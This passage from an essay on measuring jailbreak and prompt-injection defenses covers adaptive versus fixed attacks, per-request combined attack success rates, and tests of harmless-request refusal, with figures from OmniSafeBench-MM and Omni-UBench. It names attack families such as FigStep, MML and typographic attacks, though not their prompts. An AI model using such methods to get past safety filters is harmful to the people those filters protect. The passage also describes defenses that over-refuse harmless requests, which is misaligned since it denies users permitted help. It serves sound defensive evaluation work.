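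The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found a similar difference. Fixed disguises, such as encoding or splitting the request, no longer did much against these models, probably because safety training covers them. Adaptive attacks did far better. A defense or model can score well against known attacks because its developers trained on the same kinds.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks that plant instructions in text. The researchers averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defense. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, which may have widened the gap. The researchers used a small set because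 running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Saving resources is also the main argument for fixed tables, which are easy to rerun after each release and can quickly show that a defense has failed.

### Scoring by the best attack per request

How a tester combines several attacks can change the result as much as the choice of attacks. In an invented example, a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a defended model using three attacks.

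| Attack | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | 3 |
| Typographic | 20 |
| Search | 35 |
| At least one of the three | 45 |

An attacker who can try all three attacks gets a harmful answer to 45% of the requests. The search succeeds on 35 requests, the typographic attack succeeds on 9 that the search missed, and the pixel attack adds one more. A paper would report 3% if it tested only pixel perturbations, about 19% if it averaged the three attacks, and 35% if it reported only the strongest one.

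Athalye and colleagues recommended the last kind of score for image classifiers, counting each image by the attack that works best on it. For jailbreaks, let sₐ(x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on request x and 0 otherwise, with N requests in total:

strongest single attack = maxₐ (1/N) Σₓ sₐ(x)

best attack per request = (1/N) Σₓ maxₐ sₐ(x)

The combined rate can never be lower than the average. Adding a weak attack can lower the average but not the combined rate. If the tester added two more pixel attacks that broke the same three requests, the average would drop from 19% to 13%, but the combined rate would stay at 45%.

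OmniSafeBench-MM reports each attack separately, so its figures give only a range for each combined rate. If all four attacks used the same requests, the combined rate is at least the strongest attack's rate and at most the sum of all four rates, capped at 100%. The table gives these limits for GPT-4o, in percent.

| Defense | Average of four attacks | Combined, at least | Combined, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
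| None | 25.5 | 56.6 | 100 |
| JailGuard | 19.6 | 56.1 | 78.5 |
| CIDER | 19.5 | 55.5 | 78.0 |
| ECSO | 13.7 | 27.5 | 54.6 |
| AdaShield | 12.4 | 37.9 | 49.7 |
| MLLM-Protector | 5.9 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| QGuard | 5.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 |

CIDER's average is 19.5%, but an attacker who tries all four of these attacks could break more than half of the requests. The defenses may also rank differently by combined rate. AdaShield has a better average than ECSO, but its combined rate could be worse. Jia and colleagues could settle this from the results they already have.

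Each attack added to the combined rate gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, as each extra attempt does in a long search, so someone should read the answers behind a combined score. Comparing two defenses also requires testing both with the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A defense that refuses everything has a combined rate of zero. To catch this, the tester needs harmless requests in the same formats as the attacks. If pancake recipes are forbidden, for example, a harmless request might be an image containing a written request for a soup recipe. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) does this by pairing the same typed instruction with either an image of a dangerous request or an image of a question about how to bake a cake.

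Suppose the tester adds 100 such harmless requests to the earlier example.

| System | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 45 | 4 |
| Defense A | 5 | 70 |
| Defense B | 15 | 8 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 100 |

Defense A looks better on attacks alone, but most operators would choose defense B. OmniSafeBench-MM reports no test on harmless requests, although Jia and colleagues write that some defenses make models less helpful. Its lowest attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret. For example, QGuard may recognize the harmful request inside an MML input, or it may reject any message that asks the model to decode a picture.

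Ordinary image questions aren't enough for this check. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models as filters for harmful inputs. When given harmless pictures paired with typed instructions like those that accompany jailbreak images, the filters flagged an average of 46% of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of each kind of input that five of the filters flagged.

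| Filter | FigStep | MML | Harmless, jailbreak-style wording | Ordinary image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 93 | 37 | 2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90 | 95 | 25 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95 | 67 | 74 | 21 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

MultiGuard caught every FigStep and MML input and flagged no ordinary image questions, but it did flag harmless pictures paired with jailbreak-style wording. It seems to react largely to the wording. MiMo-V2.5 caught nearly as many attacks with far fewer false alarms, so a high detection rate doesn't require blocking everything unusual.

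Wang, Chen and colleagues also combine safety, performance on ordinary inputs and reliability into one score, the cube root of their product. A filter that blocks everything gets zero because it fails completely on ordinary inputs. But a defense with a serious weakness can still score well. OmniGuard-7B missed 91% of the MML inputs and Gemini missed 7%, yet they scored 86.0 and 87.6 out of 100.
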